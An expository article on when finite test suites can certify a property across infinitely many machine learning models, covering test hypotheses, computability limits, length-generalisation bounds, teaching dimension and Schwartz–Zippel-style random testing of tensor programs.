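# Whether finite tests can certify a property for infinitely many machine learning models

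## What it means to certify a family of models

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. Engineers test a model by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what they wanted. A test suite is a finite list of such checks, each of which passes or fails. People often use a suite to support much wider claims, about every input the model could receive or every model of a given design. Certifying a family of models, inputs, sizes or parameter settings means establishing that a property holds for every member, either with certainty or with a stated probability of error. A finite suite can sometimes certify an infinite family, depending on what the tester already knows about the family.

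The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, because the extra term in g is zero there. At 3 they give 3 and 9. A tester who declared them equal after comparing them only at 0, 1 and 2 would be wrong.

Now suppose the tester compares two other polynomials, finds that they agree at the same three points, and knows beforehand that both have degree at most 2, meaning that neither has a power of x above x². This time the three checks prove that the polynomials are equal everywhere. Their difference also has degree at most 2, and it has a root at each of the three points. A nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most two roots, so the difference must be zero. By the same argument, two polynomials of degree at most d are equal if they agree at d + 1 distinct points.

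The same tests pass in both cases, so the tester cannot tell from them which case applies. Certification depends on the bound on the degree. Without it, no finite set of points is enough, because one can always add a term that is zero at all of them. A test hypothesis is an assumption about the family, such as this bound, under which passing a finite suite implies that the property holds for every member.

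### Inputs, weights and sizes

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the notation of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), layer i computes x_i = σ(W_i x_{i−1} + B_i). It multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers W_i, adds a second list B_i, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The entries of W_i and B_i are adjustable, and all of them are called weights here. The architecture is everything except the values of the weights: how many layers there are, how wide each is, how they connect, and which σ they use. Training changes the weights but normally leaves the architecture the same.

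*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the notation f(x; θ) for a network with input x and weights θ. A "for all" statement about a property P can cover infinitely many inputs, infinitely many settings of the weights, or systems of unlimited size, and each is a different claim.

- **Inputs.** The weights θ stay fixed, and the claim is: for all x in X, P holds of f(x; θ). A typical case is that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given one.
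- **Weights.** The architecture stays fixed, and the claim is: for all θ in Θ, P holds of f(·; θ). A layer that rescales its outputs to positive numbers summing to 1, for example, should do so whatever values training has produced.
- **Sizes or configurations.** There is now one system f_n for each size n, and the claim is: for all n, P holds of f_n. An optimised program for multiplying tables of numbers should agree with the plain version on tables of every size.

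Real claims often combine several "for all" conditions, as in "for all n, for all weights at size n, for all inputs". A method that handles one of them may not handle the others. For example, a proof that a trained network gives the same label to every picture in some region covers many inputs but only one set of weights θ, so it no longer applies after further training.

All three statements rule out exceptions. Much of the evidence about models supports only a weaker claim, that P holds with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn at random from some distribution. A model can satisfy this with a tiny ε and still fail on infinitely many inputs. The tester also sees only a sample, which may be a lucky one. If a model fails on 1% of inputs, 300 independent random tests will all pass about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300). So 300 passes support the claim "fails on less than 1% of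 inputs" with 95% confidence, but they don't show that the model will pass on any particular untested input. Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall (1997) built a software testing method around two numbers of this kind, an estimate of the program's reliability and an estimate of the risk a vendor takes in quoting that reliability to a client.

A claim with no exceptions can also have a probability of error. In random algebraic tests, the tester compares two programs at random points and, if they agree, concludes that they are equal on every input. The conclusion can be false only if the random points missed every difference between the programs, and the tester can bound the probability of that.

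### Tests, proofs and counterexamples

A property of a model usually consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Two models are equivalent if they give the same output on every input, so a counterexample to equivalence is an input on which their outputs differ, also called a distinguishing input.

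*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, describes black-box testing as assuming no knowledge of the implementation, while a white-box tester has access to its details. For a neural network, a black-box check uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box check may also use the weights and the intermediate values that the layers compute.

Formal verification is the main alternative to testing, which covers only one input at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a verifier as producing a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that the conditions defining one have no solution, the property holds. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, which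 means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Verifiers have still become much faster in recent years.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT and NNV among the entrants. PyRAT is sound because it computes bounds that are certain to contain every output the network can produce. Its developers describe it as complete for networks whose σ is ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. NNV includes a method that handles larger networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

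The scoring rules of that competition reflect the difference between proof and counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that anyone can run. A single run can confirm a counterexample, but there is no such short check for the claim that none exists. Each contest covers one property of one network with fixed weights, under one time limit, so even a perfect score would certify families of inputs but not families of weights or sizes.

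"Soundness" means something different in the testing literature than in verification. In *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019), a test suite is complete when it is both sound, meaning that a correct system never fails it, and exhaustive, meaning that every incorrect system fails it. Exhaustiveness is therefore closer to what verification engineers call soundness.

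### The origins in software testing

A finite family can be so large that, for exhaustive testing, it might as well be infinite. Programmers met this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Neural networks on real computers also have finitely many possible inputs, because the inputs have finite precision, but a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades already has 2^6272 possible values.

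Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show ...". People tend to quote this without its premise, which is that a tester who treats the mechanism as a black box can only sample its cases, and sampling reaches a negligible fraction of them. His remedy, described in *On the reliability of programs*, was to study the internal structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". This conviction is a test hypothesis, which the tester has argued for from the program text. Dijkstra hoped that for software such reasoning would reduce the number of necessary tests to zero.

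In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, and they gave two conditions for this. They studied the criterion a tester uses to choose test sets, such as "run every statement at least once". Bougé states the two conditions in logical form in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985). A criterion is reliable if the test sets it admits either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, the criterion admits at least one test set that fails.

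To prove the theorem, suppose that a criterion is both reliable and valid and that one admitted test set passes. Since the criterion is reliable, all admitted sets pass. If the program had an error, at least one admitted set would fail, because the criterion is valid. None fails, so the program is correct.

The polynomials illustrate both properties if g is a faulty program that should compute f. The criterion "any three distinct points" is valid because {0, 1, 3} exposes the error, but it is unreliable because {0, 1, 2} does not. The criterion "exactly the points 0, 1 and 2" is reliable because it admits only one set, but it is not valid because that set misses the error. According to Zhu and colleagues, Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties. If a criterion is unreliable, two of its admitted sets give different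 results, so the program fails on one of them, and that is enough to make the criterion valid. Zhu and colleagues also cite Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements in general.

This makes the definitions rather trivial for a single program. If the program is correct, every criterion qualifies, and if it is faulty, a criterion qualifies only when every test set it admits fails. The definitions become useful when applied to all the programs that the one under test might be. Bougé does this explicitly by replacing the individual program with a family of potential implementations that includes it. If the family contains only polynomials of degree at most 2, then "any three distinct points" is reliable and valid for every member, and the tester need not know which member is being tested. Bougé also divides the work into a "transcendental part", proving that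 the criterion is good, and a "calculable part", running the tests. Running more tests does not reduce the amount to be proved.

*Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) shows what the unproved part might look like in practice. It starts from the exhaustive test set, which contains every instance of every rule in a program's specification and is generally infinite, and adds hypotheses until a finite part of that set is enough. One of its examples is a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. A rule in the specification is that if a ≤ b, then inserting a into a list that begins with b puts a at the front. The exhaustive set has a test of this rule for every a, every b and every possible remainder of the list.

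A regularity hypothesis reduces the number of cases left to test. At level k, it is the assumption that if the rule holds for all lists of complexity up to k, it holds for all lists. With k = 3, and complexity measured by the number of operations needed to write the list down, there are seven forms to test. If lists are built only from the empty list and the operation that adds an element, only three forms remain, the lists of length zero, one and two. In the terms of later work, the hypothesis is that k is a cutoff, meaning that a property that holds for all sizes up to k also holds for every larger size.

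A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that if the rule holds for one number, it holds for all of them. Bernot and colleagues concede that this is strong and may seem unreasonable, but add that testers make the assumption all the time without stating it. They also show how it can fail when applied carelessly. If a = 2 and b = 0, the condition a ≤ b is false, so the test checks nothing. For a second program, which decides whether a list is sorted, four situations matter, because the first two elements may or may not be in order and the rest of the list may or may not be sorted. The lists (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6) fall into the same situation, although they look like varied tests. The solution is to assume uniformity only within each situation and to test each one.

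Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test suites. A tester who assumes almost nothing must run the whole exhaustive set, while one who assumes the program is correct needs no tests.

Bernot and colleagues also construct a program that violates a hypothesis most testers would grant. The program implements a stack, a pile of values in which one can add a value on top, remove the top value or read it. The hypothesis is that one can decide whether two stacks are equal by comparing their heights and then reading and removing the values one by one. But this program keeps a hidden count of additions since the last removal, and when the count is exactly 1, reading the top returns the height of the stack instead of the value. Suppose one stack is built by adding 1, and another by adding 1, adding 2 and removing the 2. The usual comparison finds them equal, as they should be, because it never raises the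 hidden count to 1. But if a 0 is then added to each, reading the top returns 0 for the first and 2 for the second, revealing a fault that anyone who read the code would see.

Reading the code can also establish the hypothesis, so that it need not be taken on trust. *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes* (Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux, 2000) extends the fact about polynomials to recursive programs. It arranges simple recursive functions on the natural numbers in levels. Level 1 holds the constant functions and those that add a fixed number. A function at a higher level starts from a constant and obtains each next value by applying a function from the level below. Every level contains infinitely many functions, but the paper proves that the inputs 0 to i are enough to tell apart any two different functions at level i.

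They applied this to a program that reverses lists, to check whether the output always has the same length as the input. An automatic analysis of the program text extracts the function from input length to output length and places it at level 3. If the lengths always match, this function returns its input unchanged. The function that does so belongs to level 1, and therefore also to level 3. Running the program on four arbitrary lists, of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, is then enough to determine whether the property holds for lists of every length.

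## Why tests alone cannot settle an unrestricted family

The faulty polynomial in the previous section passed its three tests because it contained an extra term that was zero at all of them. A neural network can contain a similar term, and three units (a unit computes one of the numbers in a layer's output) are enough to build it. ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a < b < c, with b midway between a and c, and let

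h(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − b) + ReLU(x − c).

To the left of a, all three terms are zero. Between a and b, only the first term is nonzero, so h rises with slope 1. Between b and c, the second term adds a slope of −2, so h falls with slope −1 and returns to zero at c. To the right of c, the sum is (x − a) − 2(x − b) + (x − c) = 2b − a − c, which is zero because b is the midpoint. The graph of h is a triangular bump of height b − a between a and c, and h is zero everywhere else.

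Suppose a tester runs a network f at the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every output is right. Let h(x) = max(0, x − 1.2) − 2 max(0, x − 1.5) + max(0, x − 1.8), which is a bump between 1.2 and 1.8. At 0 and 1 every term of h is zero. At 2 the terms are 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0, and at 3 they are 1.8 − 3.0 + 1.2 = 0. The network f + 1000h therefore passes the same four tests as f. But h is 0.3 at 1.5, so if f is right there, f + 1000h is wrong by 300. Adding tests narrows the gaps between tested inputs, but any finite suite leaves a gap that a narrower bump fits inside, and multiplying that bump by a larger factor can make the error as large as one likes.

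The construction also works for networks with many inputs. For an untested input x*, we replace x in h with a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. The bump misses a test t if w·t differs from w·x* and the bump is narrow enough. Each test rules out only the w that are perpendicular to x* − t, and finitely many tests cannot rule out every w. In a deep network, three extra units in the first layer compute the pieces of the bump, and one extra unit in each later layer passes it on. ReLU leaves the bump unchanged because h is never negative.

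Fixing the architecture does not help if it can include the three units, because some setting of its weights then produces a bump in any gap. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help either. The networks f and f + 1000h give identical answers on every test so far, so the tester would choose the same tests for both. Random tests might hit the bump, but the chance shrinks as the bump gets narrower.

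Restricting some of a network's parameters can help. Consider networks with one input and one hidden layer, in which every unit computes ReLU(x − o) and the offset o is one of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 10. The output is a constant plus a weighted sum of these units, where the constant and weights can be any real numbers, so the family is infinite. Each network is constant below 0, linear between neighbouring multiples of 0.1, and linear above 10. Tests at the 101 multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 10, plus one at 11, therefore determine the whole function. These functions can still have bumps, but the narrowest is 0.2 wide and peaks at a tested point.

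*A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) gives a general condition for a test suite to be complete for a family in which some members are designated correct. Every correct member must differ from every incorrect member on at least one test, but correct members need not differ from each other. One of the paper's examples is the family of all programs from integers to integers that are either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, where the increasing ones are correct. The family is infinite and its members can be arbitrarily complicated, yet the inputs 3 and 5 form a complete suite, because a program is correct exactly when its output at 3 is smaller than its output at 5. The bump defeats a suite because it makes a correct network incorrect without changing any test result. No change can do that to an increasing program without taking it outside this family.

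### Reading the program, and running it for longer

A tester who could read the weights of f + 1000h would find the bump. A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear on each, so an algorithm that knows the weights can, in principle, always find such a bump by examining the regions one by one. Programs in general have no such structure. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops.

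Suppose an algorithm H could always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.

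Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of the function a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose an algorithm R could decide such a property. Assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks it (otherwise, argue about the opposite property), and choose some program g that has it. To find out whether p halts on x, write a program q that first runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs g on q's own input. If p halts on x, q computes the same function as g, so it has the property. Otherwise, q never halts, so it lacks the property. Applying R to q would therefore solve the halting problem, so R cannot exist.

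Rice's theorem also limits white-box testing. Suppose an algorithm could read any program and produce a finite list of tests, each certain to finish, that the program passes exactly when it has the desired property. Running those tests would decide the property, which the theorem rules out. The theorem applies to programs that call a network repeatedly and store the results in unbounded memory, but not to a single pass through a fixed-size network, which always halts after a fixed number of arithmetic steps.

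A single run of such a program can confirm a violation, such as sending a forbidden message. But a program that has not sent the message after a week may still send it later. A search through all inputs, running each for longer and longer, will eventually find any violation of this kind, but it will never end if there is none. No other method can confirm compliance in every case where it holds. If one could, a tester could run it alongside the search and decide the property by whichever finished first, which is impossible in general.

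Rodríguez and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a test. In their framework, a test cannot distinguish a system that sends one message and then hangs forever from one that sends the same message, later sends another and stops, because no amount of waiting rules out the second message. Time stamps make the difference detectable. If the correct system sends its second message at 2.7 seconds, a tester who has not seen it by then knows that something is wrong. For the same reason, a violation is not always easier to confirm than compliance. No finite observation can show a violation of "every request eventually gets an answer", but if the requirement sets a five-second deadline, a tester can confirm a violation five seconds after the request.

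When a machine behaves randomly, even an infinite test suite can fail to reveal a fault. In another of their examples, the correct machine always outputs b on input a, while a faulty one may output either b or c. The faulty machine could output b every time, however often the tester repeats the input. The tester therefore cannot be certain that a machine is correct without some assumption about how often a faulty one outputs c.

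### Descriptions of bounded size

Suppose the tester knows that the program's description is at most c bits long. There are only 2^(c+1) − 1 strings of zeros and ones of that length or shorter, so the family is finite, and some finite test suite distinguishes all its different members. Suppose all m functions in the family start in one group. Whenever a group contains two different functions, adding an input on which they differ splits the group by output. Each new test creates at least one more group, and there can be at most m groups, so m − 1 tests are enough.

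The argument requires inputs on which functions differ but gives no method of finding them. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, determined exactly when such a method exists. They consider functions that take a string of zeros and ones and answer 0 or 1. Each function has a finite description, and an algorithm can use the description to compute the function's answer for any string. The second condition is called decidable membership because the algorithm decides whether a string belongs to the set of strings with answer 1. Each description has a size, which may be its length or another computable measure, as long as, for every c, an algorithm can list the finitely many descriptions of size c or less.

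The length complexity N(c) is the smallest number n such that any two different functions with descriptions of size at most c differ on some string of length at most n. Testing all strings up to length N(c) therefore distinguishes every such pair. The theorem is that an algorithm can compute an upper bound on N(c) for every c if and only if equivalence is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell for any two descriptions whether they give the same function.

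Suppose first that an algorithm computes a bound B(c), which is never smaller than N(c). It yields the following procedure for deciding equivalence:

1. Given two descriptions p and q, let c be the larger of their sizes.
2. Compute B(c).
3. Run p and q on every string of length up to B(c). There are finitely many strings, and every run ends because membership is decidable.
4. If the answers differ anywhere, report that the functions are different. Otherwise, report that they are equivalent.

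The procedure is plainly right when it reports "different". It is also right when it reports "equivalent", because any two different functions of size at most c differ on some string of length at most N(c), and the procedure has tried all those strings.

For the converse, suppose that an algorithm decides equivalence. It yields a procedure for computing N(c):

1. List all descriptions of size at most c.
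2. For each pair, use the algorithm to decide whether the two functions are equivalent, and skip the pair if they are.
3. If they are different, run both on longer and longer strings until their answers differ, and record the length at which this happens.
4. When no pairs remain, return the largest recorded length.

The search in step 3 always ends because the algorithm has already established that a difference exists. Without that earlier check, the search would run forever on an equivalent pair, and there would be no way to tell from its progress whether it was about to find a difference. This completes the proof.

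The bound is computable for finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states as their only memory. Chen and colleagues prove that strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to separate automata with at most c states. For ten states, that means strings of length up to 18, of which there are 524,287. Context-free grammars are sets of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. An efficient algorithm decides whether a grammar generates a given string, but no algorithm decides whether two grammars generate the same strings. By the theorem, no computable function of c is always at least N(c) for these grammars. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) used the same theorem in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* to show that an idealised class of transformers, the networks behind language models, also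 has no computable bound.

For any single value of c, N(c) is a definite whole number, and a trivial program exists that prints it. For grammars, the theorem rules out a single method that produces a sufficient number for every c. A tester might still find a bound for a particular small c by a special argument, but would keep needing new arguments as c grew.

The theorem concerns a single test suite that separates every pair in the family. If the functions output only 0 or 1, such a suite can exist only for a finite family, because k tests have at most 2^k possible sets of results. The 102 tests above could separate infinitely many networks because each output was a real number that the tester could read exactly.

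### Testing as identification

A test suite that separates all members of a family also identifies which member is running, so testing is a form of learning from examples. Learning theory has the same distinction between knowing and merely being right, which Chen and colleagues trace to work by E. Mark Gold in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner sees more and more strings with their correct answers and guesses which function produced them. The learner identifies the function in the limit if from some point on the guess is always right. If an algorithm can list every function in the class and membership is decidable, the learner can achieve this by always guessing the first function on the list that fits the data so far. This works because the correct answer for some string eventually rules out each wrong function listed before the true one.

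However, the learner may never detect that this point has come. Gold's stricter notion, finite identification, lets the learner wait as long as necessary before guessing, but any guess must be correct. Finite identification fails for the class of functions that answer 1 on only finitely many strings. After seeing the answers for all strings up to length 20, for example, the learner cannot exclude a function that also answers 1 on some string of length 21, just as four tests could not exclude the bump. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner also receives an upper bound on the size of the true description, finite identification becomes possible exactly when N(c) has a computable bound. The learner computes this bound, waits until the data include all strings up to that length, and then returns the smallest description that fits. Angluin's definition of exact identification is equally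 strict, requiring the method to halt and make one guess that is exactly right.

In software testing, Budd and Angluin studied in 1982 what it means for test data to show that a program is correct. Under one of their two definitions, a test set is adequate for a program P, relative to a set of alternative programs, if every alternative that agrees with P on the tests is equivalent to P. If the alternatives include a correct program and P passes every test, then P must be correct, because the correct program agrees with P on the tests and is therefore equivalent to it. In 1983, Weyuker proposed judging a test set by whether an inference procedure can recover a program equivalent to P from P's inputs and outputs on those tests.

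Cherniavsky and Smith (1987), in *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing*, found many simple classes of programs that a learner can identify in the limit but for which an adequate finite test set may not exist. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996), therefore based their method for generating tests on finite identification. The procedure starts with no tests and a finite set of alternatives to P, the program under test. It repeatedly looks for an alternative P′ that agrees with P on all tests so far. If P′ is equivalent to P, the procedure removes it from the set. Otherwise, it looks for an input on which P and P′ differ and adds that input to the suite. The suite is adequate once no remaining alternative agrees with P on every test.

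This provably works if equivalence is decidable for the programs involved. The implementation, however, uses a time-limited search instead of a decision procedure. If an alternative differs from P only on an input the search did not reach, the implementation would treat it as equivalent and remove it from the set, and the resulting suite might not detect that fault.

A tester, unlike a learner, often knows the right function beforehand. The tester must then choose examples that exclude every other member of the family, as a teacher does for a student. Goldman and Kearns used this idea in *On the Complexity of Teaching* to define the teaching dimension of a class of functions. A teaching set for a function is a set of labelled examples that fits this function and no other in the class. As Simon and Telle (2026) formulate it, the teaching dimension is the smallest k such that every function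 in the class has a teaching set of at most k examples. It is therefore the number of tests needed to certify the hardest function in the class when the tester may choose a different test suite for each function.

Consider the functions on the integers that output 1 at or above some threshold t and 0 below it. A 0 at 49 and a 1 at 50 certify that the threshold is 50. Every threshold has a teaching set of two such tests, so the teaching dimension is 2, even though the class is infinite and no single finite suite separates all its members. If the threshold can be any real number, the teaching dimension is infinite. The tests at 49 and 50 are then also consistent with a threshold of 49.5, and however close together the two tests are, other possible thresholds lie between them.

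Other classes are simple but need far more tests. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number and should always answer 0, and the only possible faults are answering 1 on exactly one of the 4,294,967,296 inputs. Each test rules out one fault, so certifying the correct program requires testing every input. A single test can identify a faulty program if the tester knows which input to try.

### The objection that real computers are finite

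Like Dijkstra's multiplier, a real computer has finitely many possible inputs. It also has finitely many internal states, so the impossibility results above do not strictly apply to it. Even halting is decidable for a program with a fixed amount of memory and no further input. A program with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

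Testing every input is practical for very small cases. A network with one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values to test, and a computer that runs a billion tests per second would finish in just over four seconds, given a program that checks each answer. With two such inputs, there are 2^64 cases, and the same computer would need about 585 years. With five, there are 2^160 cases, and it would need roughly 5 × 10^31 years. Waiting for a program to repeat a state is no more practical, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

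Checking a claim by testing every setting of the weights is infeasible even for very small networks. A network with one input and three hidden units has ten parameters: an input weight, an offset and an output weight for each unit, plus a final constant. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, there are 2^320, or about 2 × 10^96, settings, and each would need 4.3 billion tests, one for each possible 32-bit input.

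The bump is also possible in finite precision. There are 8,388,608 standard 32-bit numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, equally spaced. If b is one of them and a and c are its two neighbours, the bump changes the output at b and nowhere else in that range, because the computer carries out the subtractions in h without rounding for inputs between 1 and 2. A million tests in that range would still leave more than seven million places where the bump could go undetected.

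If there are finitely many inputs, testing all of them can therefore certify a program, but skipping even one still requires a test hypothesis, such as the restriction on offsets that made 102 tests sufficient. Exhaustive testing also certifies the program only for the machine on which it was tested. A computer with more memory can hold larger tables that those tests did not include, so they cannot establish that the program handles tables of every size.

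## Testing algebraic identities in tensor programs

Two polynomials in one variable of degree at most d are equal if they agree at d + 1 distinct points. Much of the arithmetic in a neural network also consists of polynomials, but with thousands or millions of variables. Networks store their data and weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A list is a tensor with one axis, a table (or matrix) has two, and a colour image has three (height, width and colour channel). Each entry of the product of two matrices A and B is a sum of terms, each an entry of A times an entry of B, so it is a polynomial of degree 2 in the entries of A and B.

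Compilers rewrite tensor programs to make them faster. A compiler might replace AB + AC with A(B + C), which takes one matrix multiplication instead of two. Because the program takes the weights as input tensors, a proof that the two versions are equivalent covers all values of the weights and other inputs, but only for matrices of the given sizes.

For 2 by 2 matrices, the identity has 12 variables, and no term contains the same variable twice. The values of such a polynomial at the points where every variable is 0 or 1 determine it, so passing all 2^12 = 4,096 tests proves the identity. For 100 by 100 matrices, the identity has 30,000 variables, so the same method would need 2^30,000 tests.

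### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

Random tests avoid this growth but have a small probability of error. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, from around 1980, concerns a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, meaning that no term multiplies more than d variables together, counting repeats. If a tester picks each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S with |S| elements, the polynomial is zero at the chosen point with probability at most d/|S|, regardless of how many variables it has.

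The proof is by induction on the number of variables. With one variable, a nonzero polynomial has at most d roots, so a random element of S is a root with probability at most d/|S|. For a nonzero polynomial P with several variables, let x be a variable that occurs in P, and let k be its highest power. Then P is x^k·Q plus terms with lower powers of x, where Q is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − k. If the values of those other variables are picked first, Q becomes zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|, by the induction hypothesis. If Q is not zero, P becomes a polynomial in x alone of degree k, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

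For program tests, S is usually the integers modulo a prime p, where arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by p. Suppose a faulty program for A(B + C) leaves out the product a₁₂c₂₁ when it computes the top-left entry. The correct and faulty entries then differ by a₁₂c₂₁, a polynomial of degree 2. With p = 101, a random test misses the fault if either factor is zero, which happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or 1.97%, just under the lemma's bound of 2/101, or 1.98%.

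A program with a fault of degree 2 passes k independent tests with probability at most (2/p)^k. For p = 101 and five tests, this bound is about 3 in a billion. For p = 2^31 − 1, it is 9.3 × 10^−10 after one test and below 10^−18 after two.

Arithmetic modulo p is exact, so rounding errors cannot affect the comparison. A difference whose coefficients are all multiples of p could go undetected, but the coefficients in these programs are normally small whole numbers, far below 2^31 − 1.

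### Which outputs to test

In 2021, Wang, Zhai and colleagues built the lemma into *PET*, a compiler that tries rewrites known to give wrong outputs at some positions. One such rewrite involves convolution, which replaces each pixel of an image with a weighted sum of the pixel and its neighbours. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, often handle one wide image faster than two narrow ones, so the compiler joins two images side by side. Pixels along the seam then have neighbours from the wrong image, which makes their outputs wrong. PET has to find and recompute these outputs among what may be millions of values.

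PET does this for multi-linear programs. An operation is multi-linear if it is linear in each input tensor while the others stay fixed: doubling one input doubles the output, and replacing one input with a sum X + Y gives the sum of the outputs for X and for Y. Matrix multiplication and convolution both qualify. For a program P with n input tensors, the output at position v is

P(I₁, ..., Iₙ)[v] = Σ I₁[L₁(v, r)] · ... · Iₙ[Lₙ(v, r)],

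where the sum runs over all r in a range R(v), and L_j(v, r), which depends linearly on v and r, is the position that the program reads in the j-th input.

In a convolution with 3 by 3 weights, r includes a vertical and a horizontal shift. At a pixel in the middle of the image, both shifts run over −1, 0 and 1. At the top-left corner, they run only over 0 and 1, because there are no pixels above or to the left. PET groups output positions with the same range R(v) into a box. This convolution has nine boxes, one for the centre, one for each edge and one for each corner.

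PET's first theorem reduces the number of positions to check in a box to m + 1, where m is the number of output axes. If two programs agree for all inputs at any one position v₀ and at its neighbours one step along each axis, they agree throughout the box. Each program computes the output at v₀ by reading certain combinations of input positions. Since L_j is linear, a step along an axis shifts all of a program's combinations by the same fixed amount. If the two programs read the same combinations at v₀ and again after one step, their shifts must be equal, because a finite set cannot coincide with a shifted copy of itself. Shifts along different axes add, so the programs agree after any number of steps within the box.

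The output of a convolution on one image has three axes, so testing four positions per box is enough, or at most 36 in all. By comparison, an output with 64 channels of 224 by 224 pixels has about 3.2 million positions. The boxes need separate tests because a fault may affect only some of them. For example, if a convolution wrongly reads pixels from the opposite side of the image at the edges, instead of zeros, its output is right at every position in the centre box but wrong around the border.

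The second theorem concerns whether two programs agree on all inputs. If two programs with n input tensors differ at an output position for some input, a random input modulo p gives equal values at that position with probability at most n/p. This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma with degree d = n, because every term multiplies one entry from each input tensor. After t independent tests, the bound is (n/p)^t. PET uses p = 2^31 − 1.

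Wang and colleagues describe this as accepting a small probability of error to reduce the work of verification. Since a compiler makes many comparisons, the small probabilities add up. Suppose it examines a million faulty convolutions (n = 2) at 36 positions each. With one test per position, the chance that any comparison gives a wrong result is at most 3.4%. A second test per position lowers that bound to about 3 in 100 billion.

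PET splits each network at its non-linear operations and applies the theorems only to the pieces between them. Even so, it ran some networks up to 2.5 times faster than the best frameworks of the time.

### Division and exponentials

Language models rely on an operation called attention, which includes a softmax. Softmax turns a list x₁, ..., x_N into positive numbers that sum to 1 by dividing each e^(x_i) by the sum of all N exponentials. The result is not a polynomial. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended random testing to LAX programs, which contain only multi-linear operations, division and exponentiation, with at most one exponentiation on any path from an input to an output.

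Division works modulo a prime because every nonzero number has an inverse. The number e has no counterpart there, but the test only needs something that obeys the rule e^(x+y) = e^x·e^y. Mirage uses powers of a number ω for which ω^q = 1 modulo p, where q is a second prime that divides p − 1. If p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, since 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. The powers of 2 modulo 7 repeat the cycle 1, 2, 4, so only the remainder of the exponent modulo 3 matters. Mirage therefore computes each value both modulo p, for use outside exponents, and modulo q, for use inside them. An exponential produces only a value modulo p, which cannot be used in another exponent, so LAX allows only one exponentiation per path.

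The difference between two LAX programs can be written as

Σ (f_i/g_i)·e^(h_i/u_i), for i from 1 to k,

where f_i, g_i, h_i and u_i are polynomials of degree at most d. Mirage's theorem assumes that the exponents h_i/u_i are all different, that no f_i, g_i or h_i is the zero polynomial, and that dk⁴ < q. A random test then gives the value zero, without dividing by zero along the way, with probability at most 1 − 1/k + o(1/k). The last term becomes negligible compared with 1/k as k grows.

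This guarantee is much weaker than that of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. With ten terms, a faulty program might pass a single test about 90% of the time, and using larger primes does not improve the bound. Repeating the test reduces the probability of error. For k terms, the number of tests needed to reach an error probability of δ grows like k·ln(1/δ), which is roughly 140 tests for ten terms and an error probability of one in a million.

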